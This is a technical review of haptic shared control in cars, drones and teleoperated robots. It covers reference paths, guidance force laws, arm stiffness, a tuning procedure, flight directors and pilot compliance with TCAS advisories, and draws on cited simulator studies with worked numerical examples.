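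Surgical robots still use simple guidance fixtures. In *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026), people tried to move a simulated instrument along a wire without touching it. A simple guiding force reduced contacts and the time taken. A force that stiffened progressively showed similar trends, but they were not statistically significant. The position of a simulated wire is known exactly, but patients' anatomy varies, and Varga and colleagues warn that errors in the model can make guidance harmful.

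A system can combine a path and a boundary, but their forces can interfere with each other. *Collaborative Teleoperation with Haptic Feedback for Collision-Free Navigation of Ground Robots* (Coffey and Pierson, 2022) describes a system for driving a small wheeled robot with a hand controller. One force pulls the operator toward a planned route around an obstacle, and another pushes away from the obstacle. If the route runs between the robot and the obstacle, the two forces point in opposite directions and can cancel out, so the operator feels no force, just as on open ground.

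### Guiding all the time or only outside a tolerance band

Coffey and Pierson's path force is zero within a tolerance band around the route, so small, harmless deviations go uncorrected and the operator does not have to attend to a constant stream of forces. Outside the band, the force grows as the robot moves away, levels off, and stops beyond a set distance, where the route has probably become irrelevant.

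The operator's normal variation is a sensible minimum width for the band, because a force that responds to smaller deviations mostly corrects random variation. De Jonge (2012), in *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, measured this variation in two trained people who repeatedly moved a hand controller around a small course. Their positions had a standard deviation of 1.25 mm, so about 95% of repetitions were within 2.5 mm of the average path. De Jonge used that figure to decide when software should change the reference, but it would also work for a tolerance band.

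The disadvantage of a band is that no force can mean all is well, the system is off, or it has failed. De Winter's objection that drivers can't always tell whether guidance is on therefore applies even more strongly to a band, because the force is zero over a whole range of positions. The first correction also comes later, when the error is larger. Which arrangement is safer depends partly on how operators react when the support stops working. A designer who uses a band could add a small light or a faint vibration to at least show that the system is on.

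### The best path or a path people take

A driver who cuts a bend by 30 cm will fight a system that uses the lane centre as its reference, although neither path is wrong. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 90 cm on each side, so the driver who cuts the bend still has 60 cm on the inside. But because the car is 30 cm from the reference, the wheel pulls outward and the driver has to hold against it through the bend.

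The alternative is a human-compatible reference, a path based on how people drive. It is one of four design choices in a steering controller developed at Delft, and the other three determine the forces. Ghys (2020) tested how closely this path needs to match the individual driver in a master's thesis, *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*.

Ghys first had 85 people drive a simulator without guidance at a fixed 80 km/h, through six left and six right bends per run. None of them habitually followed the lane centre. Twenty-seven drivers (32%) shared the most common combination of styles in left and right bends. About eight weeks later, 16 drivers with this combination and 16 who cut bends came back to drive with guidance. Each tried four references: the lane centre, the average path of each group, and a path averaged from their own earlier driving.

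The individual path consistently produced the least conflict. Ghys counted a conflict only if the driver's opposing torque exceeded a tenth of the system's maximum, which is roughly the smallest opposition a driver can feel. Drivers who adapted to the guidance also had little conflict with the average path of their own group. The wrong group's path caused conflict even before the bend began, because the common path moved the car toward the inside before a right-hand bend, while drivers who cut bends tend to swing outward first. The torque in conflict rose by 0.6 to 0.75 newton-metres.

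Less conflict did not always mean better ratings. Under the stronger of two guidance settings, drivers with the common style rated their own path 0.95 and the lane centre 0.88 on a satisfaction scale from −2 to 2. Drivers who cut bends rated the lane centre at 1 or more and their own group's average path at only 0.56, although the differences within this group were not statistically significant. These ratings weaken the case against the lane centre, but they come from short drives on an empty simulated road, so they cannot show whether drivers would tolerate years of small conflicts.

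Drivers were not satisfied with a mathematically better path either. Cutting a bend makes the curve gentler, which reduces sideways acceleration and gives the driver more time before the car would leave the lane. Ghys first simulated the experiment with a computer model of a driver. The conflict torque was 2.7 newton-metres when the guidance was less efficient than the modelled driver's own path, but only 0.4 when it was more efficient. This suggested that people would yield to a better path. But the drivers with the common style gave the bend-cutting path a satisfaction score of −0.42, and Ghys reports that they found it aggressive. A designer should test a reference on people before relying on a driver model.

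Ghys also describes an earlier comparison, by Scholtens and colleagues (2018), in which the Delft controller reduced conflicts by a factor of 2.3 compared with older controllers that only corrected errors. The Delft controller also helped drivers steer into the bend in advance, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the human-compatible reference alone.

For many drivers, the average path of people who drive like them may be a good enough reference. A driver's own path takes time to record and is itself an average, because even consistent drivers vary. The typical driver in Ghys's experiment used their usual style in only about two-thirds of bends.

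### Letting the operator's corrections move the reference

A recorded path can also go out of date because guidance changes how people move. De Jonge found this with 12 people who steered a black dot around a walled course, imagining that it was a rod in a nuclear power plant. The guidance pulled them toward either the middle of the course or their own average path, recorded earlier without guidance. This reference stayed fixed in half the conditions and changed after each lap in the other half.

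Wherever the operator was at least 2.5 mm from the reference, the software calculated a new point:

new point = 0.2 × operator's position + 0.8 × old point.

The operator's position was an estimate of where their hand would be a tenth of a second later. Suppose someone always passes a corner 5 mm inside the reference. After one lap, the reference moves 1 mm toward them, leaving a gap of 4 mm. The gap then shrinks to 3.2, 2.6 and finally 2.0 mm, when the reference stops moving. Updating slowly keeps a single unusual lap from changing the path much, but it also limits the method to movements that people repeat.

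| Starting reference | Average guiding force, fixed reference | Average guiding force, adapting reference |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the course | 0.201 N | 0.136 N |
| Operator's own recorded path | 0.211 N | 0.137 N |

Adaptation reduced the guiding force by about a third, whichever path it started from. A fixed path recorded from each person did not reduce the force compared with a fixed path through the middle of the course. De Jonge suggests that this is because people completed the course about 40% faster with guidance, and people take corners differently at higher speeds. In a tight corner where they stayed slow, the recorded path seemed to fit them better. The recorded path also led to fewer steering corrections over the whole course, and 11 of the 12 participants preferred it to the path through the middle.

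The lower force is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The guiding force was proportional to the distance between the operator and the reference, so moving the reference toward the operator was almost certain to reduce the force. Participants found the adaptive guidance more helpful and less obstructive, but adaptation had no measurable effect on their speed, errors or reported workload.

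People can also adapt to the system. One participant started with guidance toward the middle of the course and later preferred it, and the adaptive path stayed close to the middle. In such a case, it is hard to tell whether the path reflects a preference the person already had or one they formed by using the system.

An adaptive reference has another drawback for someone who supervises a machine. Guidance can act as a second opinion, but its value depends on the system making different mistakes from the operator. Suppose a driver and a system each independently take too tight a line in one bend out of 20. They both make the mistake in only one bend out of 400, so the wheel resists 19 of every 20 mistakes the driver makes. If the system has learned the tight line from the driver, it resists none of them, so the wheel feels smooth and a log of steering torques shows almost no conflict.

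De Jonge's experiment did not test whether people noticed fewer of their own errors after the reference had adapted to them. De Jonge left out laps with wall contacts when recording individual paths. As a useful safeguard, the software could also never move the reference closer than 2.5 mm to a wall. In a car, the corresponding limit would be a minimum distance to cyclists and other road users that drivers' habits cannot change. The designer could let the path adapt within that limit and save the original reference. An investigator could then see how far the path had moved from the original toward the driver's own, and a driver whose steering had become worse could return to it.

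### Inferred goals and learned paths

In many tasks the software does not know where the operator wants to go, so it has to infer a goal before it can plan a path. Coffey and Pierson's software assumes that the current command will continue for a time equal to the robot's top speed divided by its maximum acceleration. If a robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second and a maximum acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the software looks two seconds ahead. At full speed, it places the goal two metres in front of the robot.

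If that point lies inside an obstacle, the software looks further ahead until the goal is beyond the obstacle, then plans a route around it. Coffey and Pierson suggest powered wheelchairs as one application. If someone drove a wheelchair up to a table to eat, the software would treat the table as an obstacle, move the inferred goal to the far side and guide the person around it. The route may be safe, but it wouldn't let the person stop at the table as they intended.

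The mistake can also reinforce itself. If the operator yields a little to the force, their command changes. The software then infers the next goal from a command that is partly a response to the system's own force, not purely the operator's intention. A designer can reduce this effect by estimating how much of the movement the force caused, or by letting the operator choose the goal directly. Coffey and Pierson's proof that the robot will not collide assumes that the operator follows every force, so it does not cover an operator who resists.

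A learned model produces the path from examples of human behaviour. Ghys's group averages are a very simple version. Neural networks can handle far more varied situations, but they can fail in similar ways. Suppose half the drivers in the training data move 1.5 metres sideways to overtake a cyclist, and the other half stay behind without moving out. A model that averages them will recommend moving out 0.75 metres, which none of the drivers did and which may be too close to the bicycle. A model that keeps the two choices separate avoids this, but it can still choose the wrong one, or produce a smooth and plausible path in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

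An ordinary guiding force does not reveal this uncertainty. It depends on how far the operator is from the path, so the wheel pulls just as firmly toward a guess as toward a well-tested route. Reducing the force when uncertainty is high helps only if the model estimates that uncertainty reliably. The estimate is often poor in unfamiliar situations, when the operator most needs it. A designer should therefore test the estimate on cases outside the model's training data, and check the path against limits that do not come from the model.

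### One operator and several robots

A person who controls a group of drones cannot follow a separate recommended path for each one. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025) instead uses a reference for the whole group, which is that the drones stay connected so they can keep sensing and communicating with each other. Software moves the drones to maintain the connection, and the operator feels a force on a hand controller that reflects how strongly the software is acting to maintain it.

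Bernard represents the group as a network. Each link between two drones has a strength, which depends on their distance and on whether at least one has the other in its camera's field of view. From these strengths the software calculates a number called λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. If λ₂ is above zero the network is connected, and if it is zero at least one drone has been cut off. For three drones in a line with link strengths a and b,

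λ₂ = a + b − √(a² + b² − ab).

When both links have a strength of 1, λ₂ is 1. If one link weakens to 0.1, λ₂ falls to about 0.15.

In a simulator study, 20 people controlled the drones in three ways, each with and without force feedback. The benefit of feedback depended on how much of the group they were controlling. When they flew one lead drone and the others followed, feedback significantly reduced the time they needed. When they moved a virtual point that pulled several drones along, they found feedback more effective, but their times did not differ significantly. When they moved the centre of the whole group, feedback made control more intuitive and increased the area they explored.

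The force can mislead the operator if the network model is wrong. Bernard leaves to future work both obstacles that block a drone's view and the effect of a drone's tilt on what its camera can see. A wall could therefore cut a link that was still strong in the model, and the operator would feel no warning. Even when the model is right, λ₂ is a single number for the whole group. In the three-drone example, it has the same value whichever of the two links weakens, so the operator also needs a display showing which drone is about to lose contact.

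## Turning the reference into a force on the controls

Once the software has a reference, it needs a rule for how hard to push the control toward it. In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005), Griffiths and Gillespie used a virtual spring that joined the steering wheel to a home angle. The software kept moving the home angle to match the steering it recommended. The driver felt no torque from the spring at the home angle, and more torque the farther they turned the wheel from it.

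According to Abbink and colleagues, drivers followed the lane at least 30% better with this spring, and it reduced visual demand by about 29%. Griffiths and Gillespie also described the spring as difficult to tune, because the driver may struggle to overpower it if it is too stiff, and disturbances push the car too far off course if it is too weak. They chose a weak spring so that drivers could still change lanes. Even so, when there were objects in the middle of the lane, drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more of them than drivers without it.

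Abbink and colleagues found that no study of fixed-strength guidance explained how its designers chose the forces. Most designers seem to have adjusted them by trial and error. This often worked, but a setting that suits the designer's arms may not suit anyone else's.

### Two springs on one wheel

The driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring. They pull the wheel toward the angle the driver intends, and they become stiffer when the driver tenses them. Let kg be the stiffness of the guidance, r the angle it recommends, kh the stiffness of the arms and h the angle the driver intends. The wheel comes to rest at the angle x where the two torques balance:

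kg·(r − x) = kh·(x − h), so x = (kg·r + kh·h)/(kg + kh).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system recommends 20° to the left, the driver intends 5° to the right (h = −5°), and kg is 5 newton-metres per radian.

| | Firm arms | Relaxed arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness of the arms, kh | 15 N·m/rad | 2 N·m/rad |
| Angle at which the wheel settles | 1.25° left | 12.9° left |
| System's share of authority, kg/(kg + kh) | 25% | 71% |
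| Torque that each side applies | 1.6 N·m | 0.6 N·m |

The same setting gives the system a quarter of the authority in one column and almost three-quarters in the other, and a driver could go from one case to the other within a few seconds.

No single value of kg removes the difference. To let the driver with firm arms settle within 2° of the intended angle, the designer would have to cut kg to about 1.3. A spring that weak would move relaxed arms only about 40% of the way to the recommended angle, so it would give much less help to a driver who had let the car drift. Griffiths and Gillespie described this conflict.

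The formula leaves out the wheel's own tendency to return to the centre, and it treats the driver's intended angle as fixed. But a driver who sees the car going left will aim further right. With firm arms, the driver in the example could hold the wheel at 5° right by aiming for about 13° right, which takes 2.2 newton-metres of torque. The formula therefore describes the first moment of a disagreement, before the driver has noticed and corrected it. Whether the driver can then overcome the motor depends on how much torque the designer allows it to produce.

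### How the arm responds to a force

Two kinds of sensor in and near the muscles help people resist a force or give way to it. Muscle spindles sense how far and how fast a muscle stretches, and stronger feedback from them stiffens the arm. Golgi tendon organs sense the force in the tendon, and stronger feedback from them makes the arm yield. People can also stiffen a joint by tensing opposing muscles at once (co-contraction).

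Engineers call the combined result neuromuscular admittance, which is how far the limb moves in response to an outside force. A stiffer arm has a lower admittance. Experimenters usually measure admittance under three different instructions to the participant.

| Instruction | Usual name | Admittance |
|---|---|---|
| Give way to the force | Force task | High |
| Do nothing about the force | Relax task | Medium |
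| Keep the control where it is | Position task | Low |

Even a relaxed arm has some stiffness because its muscles and other tissues resist movement. Smisek (2017), in *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control*, measured this intrinsic stiffness in ten people who held a motorised side stick. The motor shook the stick in pitch and roll at a mix of 20 frequencies between 0.4 and 20 hertz. At each frequency, software compared the stick's movement with the moment between hand and stick to find the arm's admittance separately from the stick's.

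To fly a drone with such a stick, the operator must hold it away from the centre against its spring, and people cannot do this while staying relaxed. Smisek therefore asked participants to give way to the force, and made the motor shake the stick hard at frequencies high enough to suppress their reflexes. This left mainly the stiffness of the tissue. The measurements covered three levels of steady effort, and six directions because an arm yields more easily in some than in others. Smisek discarded the data of one participant whose arm was so stiff that they had probably not followed the instruction to give way.

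### Scaling the guidance to the arm

Smisek used these measurements to calculate the moment that would move the stick to the recommended angle δ*:

M = (K_arm + K_stick)·δ*.

If K_arm equals the true stiffness of the operator's arm at that moment, the stick goes exactly where the software recommends. Because that stiffness can change, the designer has to decide what value to assume. The next table shows three assumptions for a recommended angle of 10°. The stick's spring has a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per radian, as in Smisek's experiment, but the arm values are invented: 0.2 for an arm that gives way, 1 for a relaxed arm and 4 for a tense one.

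| Arm the designer assumes | Guiding moment | Stick angle with a relaxed arm | Stick angle with a tense arm | Stick angle when released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | 0.38 N·m | 7.3° | 3.7° | 11° |
| Relaxed | 0.52 N·m | 10° | 5° | 15° |
| Tense | 1.05 N·m | 20° | 10° | 30° |

Guidance tuned for a tense arm makes a relaxed operator overshoot and can be hard to overrule. Guidance tuned for an arm that gives way reaches the target only if the operator actively goes along with it, which keeps the operator more involved. Smisek prefers to assume a relaxed arm. The operator then does the least physical work, and the drone avoids the obstacle unless the operator stiffens against the guidance. The drone still steers away if the operator lets go.

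Operators often stiffen their arms because they disagree with the system. If the system measured this stiffness during operation and pushed harder to match it, it would overpower them just when they were trying to take control. Smisek therefore kept the scaling fixed in this design, and tested separately whether operators could change the system's authority through their grip.

To test the fixed scaling, Smisek had 12 other people fly a simulated drone among six buildings. The guidance steered it away from walls, with forces calculated from the first group's average. These forces reduced the operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation compared with settings that ignored the arm. Operators liked overly strong guidance less than no guidance. The result suggests that a designer does not have to measure every user. However, both tests used small groups, and the arm measurements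 came from university staff and students with an average age of 29.

The weakness of this method is that its forces move a relaxed operator's arm all the way to the recommended angle even when that angle is wrong. That may be acceptable for a force that only pushes a drone away from walls, but it is riskier for a lane-keeping system that pulls continuously toward a path.

Smisek found another danger in tasks where the operator also feels the robot's contact with objects, such as fitting a peg into a hole. The contact force and the guiding force reach the hand through the same handle, and together they can mask an error in the guidance.

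### Four separate design choices

Griffiths and Gillespie's spring pulls only when the wheel is away from its home angle. In a bend, the driver also needs torque to keep the wheel turned, because it tends to return to the centre. *Four design choices for haptic shared control* (Van Paassen, Boink and colleagues, 2017) proposed an architecture that handles these needs separately, with four parts that the designer can adjust independently.

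1. The human-compatible reference supplies the position, heading and steering angle that a person might choose at each point on the road.
2. The level of haptic support sets how much of the torque for that steering angle the motor supplies in advance. Engineers call this feedforward, because it does not wait for an error.
3. The strength of haptic feedback sets how hard the motor corrects errors after they occur.
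4. The level of haptic authority sets how stiffly the wheel resists being moved from the recommended angle.

In the block diagram, the reference feeds two parallel branches, one for support and one for feedback. The motor applies the sum of their torques to the wheel, where the driver's torque joins it, and the car's new position returns to the feedback branch. Huijsing (2022), in *Haptic steering support*, implemented the branches as follows. The support branch multiplies the reference steering angle δ_ref by the level of support L, then calculates the torque that would turn the wheel to that angle:

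θ = L·δ_ref, and T_support = J·θ″ + B·θ′ + K·θ.

J, B and K are the wheel's inertia, damping and stiffness, and the marks stand for the first and second rates of change. The feedback branch adds

T_feedback = S·(K_s·Δs + K_ψ·Δψ),

where S is the strength of feedback, Δs the sideways error, Δψ the heading error, and K_s and K_ψ their weights. The level of authority A changes the stiffness of the wheel itself, so that K = A·K₀, with K₀ as its normal value.

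In a steady bend, the inertia and damping terms are zero. If the wheel's stiffness is 4.2 newton-metres per radian, holding it at 10° takes a torque of 0.73 newton-metres. With L = 0.5, the motor supplies half of that torque and the driver supplies the rest. With L = 1, the motor supplies all of it, and the car can follow the reference with nobody holding the wheel.

The equations also show how support differs from authority. With no driver input or feedback, the wheel rests at L times the reference angle, and the stiffness K determines how hard it is to move from there. At L = 1, the wheel behaves like Griffiths and Gillespie's spring, centred on the recommended angle. A designer can raise the support without making the wheel stiffer, but a driver who disagrees must then work against more torque from the motor.

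Support in advance also partly answers de Winter's objection that drivers can't always tell whether guidance is on. A driver who follows the reference perfectly feels the wheel turn with little effort in a bend, but still feels no guidance on a straight road.

*A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) presents the first version of this architecture. Sixteen people drove with it at 24 metres per second through bends with a radius of 300 metres. They had fewer conflicts than with an older controller and used less than a third as much steering torque. Driving unaided took 2.8 times as much torque as driving with the new controller. Yet the drivers did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying than either alternative.

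The older controller had no feedforward and aimed for the centre of the road, but it corrected errors much harder. According to the published gains, one degree of heading error produced 1.8 newton-metres of torque in the older controller and 0.045 in the new one, a fortyfold difference. The older controller also responded to errors it predicted 0.7 seconds ahead. Scholtens and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the feedforward and the new reference, but their comparison can't show how much of it came from gentler corrections.

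### How much support drivers preferred

Huijsing varied the level of support and held the other three choices constant. Eighteen people, aged 22 to 57, drove a simulator at 80 km/h through bends with a radius of 205 metres. Each drove once without guidance and once at each of five levels of support, from 0.25 to 1. The reference cut the bends moderately and closely matched the drivers' average unaided path.

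Acceptance rose with the level of support. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median rating was 6.5 at a level of 0.25, 7 at 0.5, 8 at both 0.75 and 0.92, and 9 at 1. Conflict fell by 70% between the lowest and highest levels, but most of the reduction was at the lower levels, and Huijsing found no significant reduction above 0.75. Satisfaction was still significantly higher at 1 than at 0.75 or 0.92, although some individuals preferred 0.75.

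Steering effort, which Huijsing calculated from the square of the driver's torque, was 81% lower at full support than in unaided driving. At a support level of 0.25, it was higher than in unaided driving. The feedforward was too weak to help much, but the feedback was as strong as at every other level, so drivers mostly fought the corrections. A designer who lowers only the support level out of caution may therefore produce the combination that annoys drivers most.

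Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, repeat these figures and conclude that drivers accept and prefer a high level of support. They also list lateral deviation among the improvements. In Huijsing's thesis, drivers swerved about 20% less with guidance, but raising the level of support brought no clear further gain.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 70% figure. First, like Ghys, Huijsing counted a conflict only when the driver's opposing torque exceeded a tenth of the system's maximum. More support raises that maximum, so a push that counted as a conflict at a low level of support might not count at a high one. Second, the road had no traffic and the system never made a mistake, and people who agree with a path naturally like more help in following it. Some of Huijsing's drivers found the task extremely easy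 and slightly boring at high levels, and Huijsing warns that they could drift into a nearly supervisory role.

In an earlier study by Mars and colleagues, which Huijsing cites, the benefit of a different controller reached its limit well below full support. Steering effort fell at the low and medium settings but rose at the highest because drivers competed with the system for the wheel. Drivers' preference for a level of 1 therefore applies to a particular combination of a familiar path, weak corrections and a wheel of normal stiffness.

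A nominal level of 1 also needs to be checked on real hardware. At that setting, Huijsing's simulator did not turn the wheel enough to follow the intended path, apparently because the model of the wheel was inaccurate. Huijsing had to multiply the feedforward steering angle by about 1.36. Without that correction, drivers would have rated a system weaker than its nominal level.

### A pedal that stiffens as the car ahead gets closer

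Stiffness can vary. Abbink and colleagues developed an accelerator pedal for following another car, as an alternative to adaptive cruise control. The pedal signals changes in the situation through forces on the foot, and it becomes stiffer as the car ahead gets closer. Pressing further then takes more effort, but the driver still chooses the speed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver presses with 20 newtons on a pedal whose stiffness is 500 newtons per metre. The pedal goes down 4 centimetres. If the car ahead slows and the stiffness doubles, the same 20 newtons hold the pedal at only 2 centimetres. A driver who keeps pressing equally hard therefore slows down without deciding to. To keep accelerating, the driver must press with 40 newtons.

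An added force of 20 newtons would require the same total effort at 4 centimetres, but it would push the pedal all the way up against a driver who kept pressing with 20 newtons. It would also push on a foot that was only resting on the pedal. Extra stiffness has no effect until the driver presses, and its effect grows as they press further. A designer can combine the two, using a force to draw attention to a change and stiffness to show how urgent it is.

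Abbink and colleagues tried the same principle in steering by making the wheel stiffer around the recommended angle as the car approached the edge of its lane. Drivers kept to the lane better and steered less, but they sometimes fought the forces because they preferred a different path.

Another design, by Della Penna and colleagues, made the wheel less stiff around any angle that would take the car into an obstacle. In very urgent cases, the stiffness could become negative, so that the wheel pushed away from that angle and the driver had to work against it to keep heading for the obstacle. The driver still chose which side to pass on, and the system then helped with that manoeuvre. In a simulator, the design reduced crashes and steering effort compared with unaided driving. Drivers also responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner, which Abbink and colleagues attribute to responses at the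 level of nerves and muscles. They report similar responses to the pedal.

### Choosing how the force changes with distance

A robot arm can move in three dimensions, and its operator often sees it only through cameras. Boulay, Vulliez and Daney (2026), in *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation*, compared three common ways to guide such an operator. They expressed all three with one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

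F = k·f(d)·n − b·v.

Here d is the distance from the robot to a target or to the nearest point on a path, n is the direction toward it, and v is the velocity of the hand controller. The damping term b·v resists fast movement and limits oscillation. The function f determines how the force changes with distance.

| Model | f(d) | What the operator feels | Setting in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
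| Spring-damper | d | A pull toward the path that grows with any deviation | Maximum force of 12 N at 2 cm from the path |
| Guiding tube | 0 up to radius R, then d − R | Nothing inside the tube, then a pull that grows quickly | R = 8 cm, with 12 N at 8.6 cm |
| Potential field | (d/R)·e^(1 − d/R) | A pull that is strongest at distance R and weaker both closer and further away | R = 8 cm for goals; a similar repulsive field with R = 2 cm around obstacles |

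The robot moved five times as far as the operator's hand, so it deviated by 2 cm when the hand moved only 4 mm. The spring was therefore five times as stiff at the hand as its setting of 600 newtons per metre. Designers who change the scale of movement also need to retune the stiffness.

Twenty people used the robot to photograph plants on a vertical-farming shelf, with plastic tubes as obstacles. They worked in six layouts, both without guidance and with each model, and no model was best in all six. The potential field was faster than the guiding tube or no guidance in open space, but it brought the robot closer to obstacles in several other layouts. In the most cluttered layout, the spring-damper was faster than the potential field or no guidance, and both the spring-damper and the guiding tube reduced mental workload.

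Boulay and colleagues recommend a potential field in open space, a guiding tube in moderate clutter and a spring-damper in heavy clutter. The advice for moderate clutter has the weakest support. Completion times did not differ significantly in that layout, so the advice is based mainly on participants' rankings and on a larger distance from obstacles than with the potential field.

The forms of guidance compared differed in their reference as well as their force. The spring-damper and the tube used a path, while the potential field used only goals and obstacles. The spring-damper did well in heavy clutter partly because it had a safe path to follow. In two other layouts, the path ignored an obstacle, and participants trusted all forms of guidance less. The average guiding force rose in these layouts, so Boulay and colleagues suggest using it as a running measure of comfort and trust.

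Huijsing's drivers, by contrast, were happiest when the motor supplied the most torque, but that torque helped them turn the way they already meant to. In Boulay and colleagues' path guidance, a force arose only when the operator had left the path, so a large force usually meant an error or a disagreement. A designer who uses guiding force to measure discomfort should therefore leave out feedforward, or count only the force that acts against the operator.

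### Resistance that depends on direction

Pulling the operator toward a goal can mislead them when the software's estimate of that goal is uncertain. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore vary how easily the robot moves in each direction. When confidence in the inferred goal is low, the software adds damping that resists motion least toward the goal and most away from it. When confidence exceeds a threshold, the software switches to stiffness, which pulls the robot toward the goal.

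If α is the angle between the operator's command and the direction the software prefers, the two settings are

damping ∝ d₁ − d₂·cos α, and stiffness ∝ d₁ + d₂·cos α.

The constant d₁ sets the overall level of damping, and d₂ sets how much it varies with direction. If d₂ is half of d₁, damping is three times as strong when moving away from the inferred goal as when moving toward it. Damping is a cautious way to express a guess about the goal because it can only slow movements the operator has started.

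Under the rule for d₂, d₂ rises almost to d₁ as confidence approaches the threshold from below, so the damping depends strongly on direction. Just above the threshold, d₂ falls to almost zero and then rises again. Small changes in confidence around the threshold could therefore switch the robot repeatedly between strongly directional damping and stiffness that is nearly the same in all directions. A designer could avoid this with two thresholds, one for switching to stiffness and a lower one for switching back.

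Chen and colleagues use the same method to warn of singularities, positions where a robot arm can no longer move in some direction. Operators can rarely tell when the arm is approaching one. The robot becomes sluggish as the operator moves it toward a singularity, and if it gets very close, the software steers it away. The operator thus learns about a limit of the machine that a pull toward a goal would not reveal.

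Chen and colleagues tested their approach on everyday grasping tasks with two kinds of control interface. They report better performance, closer agreement between person and robot, and a better experience than with direct control or ordinary shared autonomy. But their guidance acts on the robot, not on the operator's hand controller. The software also blends the operator's commands with its own, so the doubts about who has final authority in input blending apply here too.

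### A tuning procedure

The experiments suggest the following order for tuning a wheel, stick or hand controller. The numbers are starting points from simulators, and the designer should replace them with measurements from the actual machine.

1. Run the guidance without a person on a safe course or in a simulator. Adjust the feedforward until full support follows the reference, as Huijsing did with the factor of 1.36. If the path itself is wrong, correct the path and leave the force alone.
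2. Measure the stiffness, damping and inertia of the control. Then measure users' arms while they relax, resist and give way, in the posture and with the grip they will use at work. Include the weakest and strongest people who will operate the machine.
3. Choose how the force should change with distance. A tube suits tasks with many acceptable paths, and a spring suits tasks where the path is reliable and there is little room. Check that forces from separate goals and obstacles do not cancel each other out.
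4. Set the feedforward before the feedback. In a car like Huijsing's, start at about 0.75, where conflict had almost stopped falling. Go higher only if tests show that drivers stay attentive, because the better ratings at 1 came from drives in which the system made no mistakes.
5. Add just enough feedback to correct drift. In Huijsing's simulations, a strength above 1.2 improved accuracy only a little, and above 2 it could make the steering unstable. If the feedforward has to be low, reduce the feedback with it.
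6. Set the stiffness around the recommended angle last. Put the measured arm stiffnesses into the formula for two springs and calculate where the control will settle for a relaxed and a firm arm. If no single value is acceptable for both, prefer the softer setting and let the stiffness rise only when the danger does.
7. Add damping until the control no longer oscillates when a relaxed operator moves it quickly or lets go.
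8. Repeat the tests with people who took no part in the tuning, and move the reference to a wrong position in some runs. Record how much torque they need to hold their own course and how far the control moves before they respond. Save these results with the final gains and the reason for each one, so that the next designer does not have to start again by trial and error.

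## Guiding by sight, sound and vibration

A light, a tone or a buzz against the skin does not move the control. In the two-spring formula, such a cue has a stiffness of zero, so the wheel settles wherever the driver's arms put it. The designer avoids most of the tuning described above, but a relaxed driver loses the help that a guiding wheel would provide. The operator has to notice the cue, interpret it, decide whether to follow it and then move the control.

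These steps take time, during which a car may travel 24 metres every second. But the cue is very easy to refuse. A driver can ignore an arrow on the dashboard by carrying on, whereas refusing a guiding wheel means holding against it. However, a driver who carries on may have rejected the arrow, misread it or never seen it, so refusal is hard to recognise.

### Flight directors

A flight director is a cockpit display that shows pilots how to pitch and bank the aircraft to reach or hold a path they have selected. In a common version, two bars cross the artificial horizon, one for pitch and one for bank. If the bank bar moves left, the pilot banks left until the bar returns to the centre. The same commands can drive the autopilot, so a pilot who follows the bars does by hand roughly what the autopilot would do.

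A simplified rule for the bank bar is

φ* = −(a·y + b·χ), with the bar's position proportional to φ* − φ.

Here φ* is the bank angle the computer calculates and φ the actual one, with positive values to the right. The aircraft is y metres to the right of the path and heads χ degrees to the right of the path's direction. In an invented example, a is 0.05° per metre and b is 1. An aircraft 200 metres right of the path and heading 6° back toward it should then bank 4° to the left. Once the pilot banks to that angle, the bar is centred, although the aircraft is still 200 metres off the path.

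A centred bar therefore means that the pilot is making the recommended correction, whether or not the aircraft has reached the path. The bar also stays centred if the pilot selects the wrong path and follows it perfectly, so pilots learn to check the bars against instruments that show the aircraft's actual position. Like a guiding wheel, the bars show precisely what to do next but little of the reason for it. Unlike the envelope limits on some aircraft, they cannot restrict what the pilot does.

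### Orders to climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives pilots more urgent guidance, using signals from nearby aircraft and working independently of air traffic control. A traffic advisory first draws the crew's attention to another aircraft. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory instructs the crew to make a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb, through a synthetic voice and coloured zones on the vertical speed display. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that the aircraft move apart. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* stresses that this works only if the crew responds immediately and correctly.

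The standard pilot model assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of g. From level flight, the aircraft needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The full response therefore takes just over eight seconds, and the pilot spends most of that time perceiving the order and deciding what to do.

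Many real responses fall short of this. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) draws on a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The table gives its results for the first advisory in each encounter. The totals also include a few orders to maintain vertical speed.

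| Order | Followed after 8 seconds | Followed after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 33 of 148 (22%) | 19 of 91 (21%) |
| Descend | 31 of 122 (25%) | 27 of 88 (31%) |
| Level off | 324 of 759 (43%) | 435 of 695 (63%) |
| All | 391 of 1,032 (38%) | 482 of 875 (55%) |

The second column covers only advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, so pilots catching up does not account for all of the difference between the columns.

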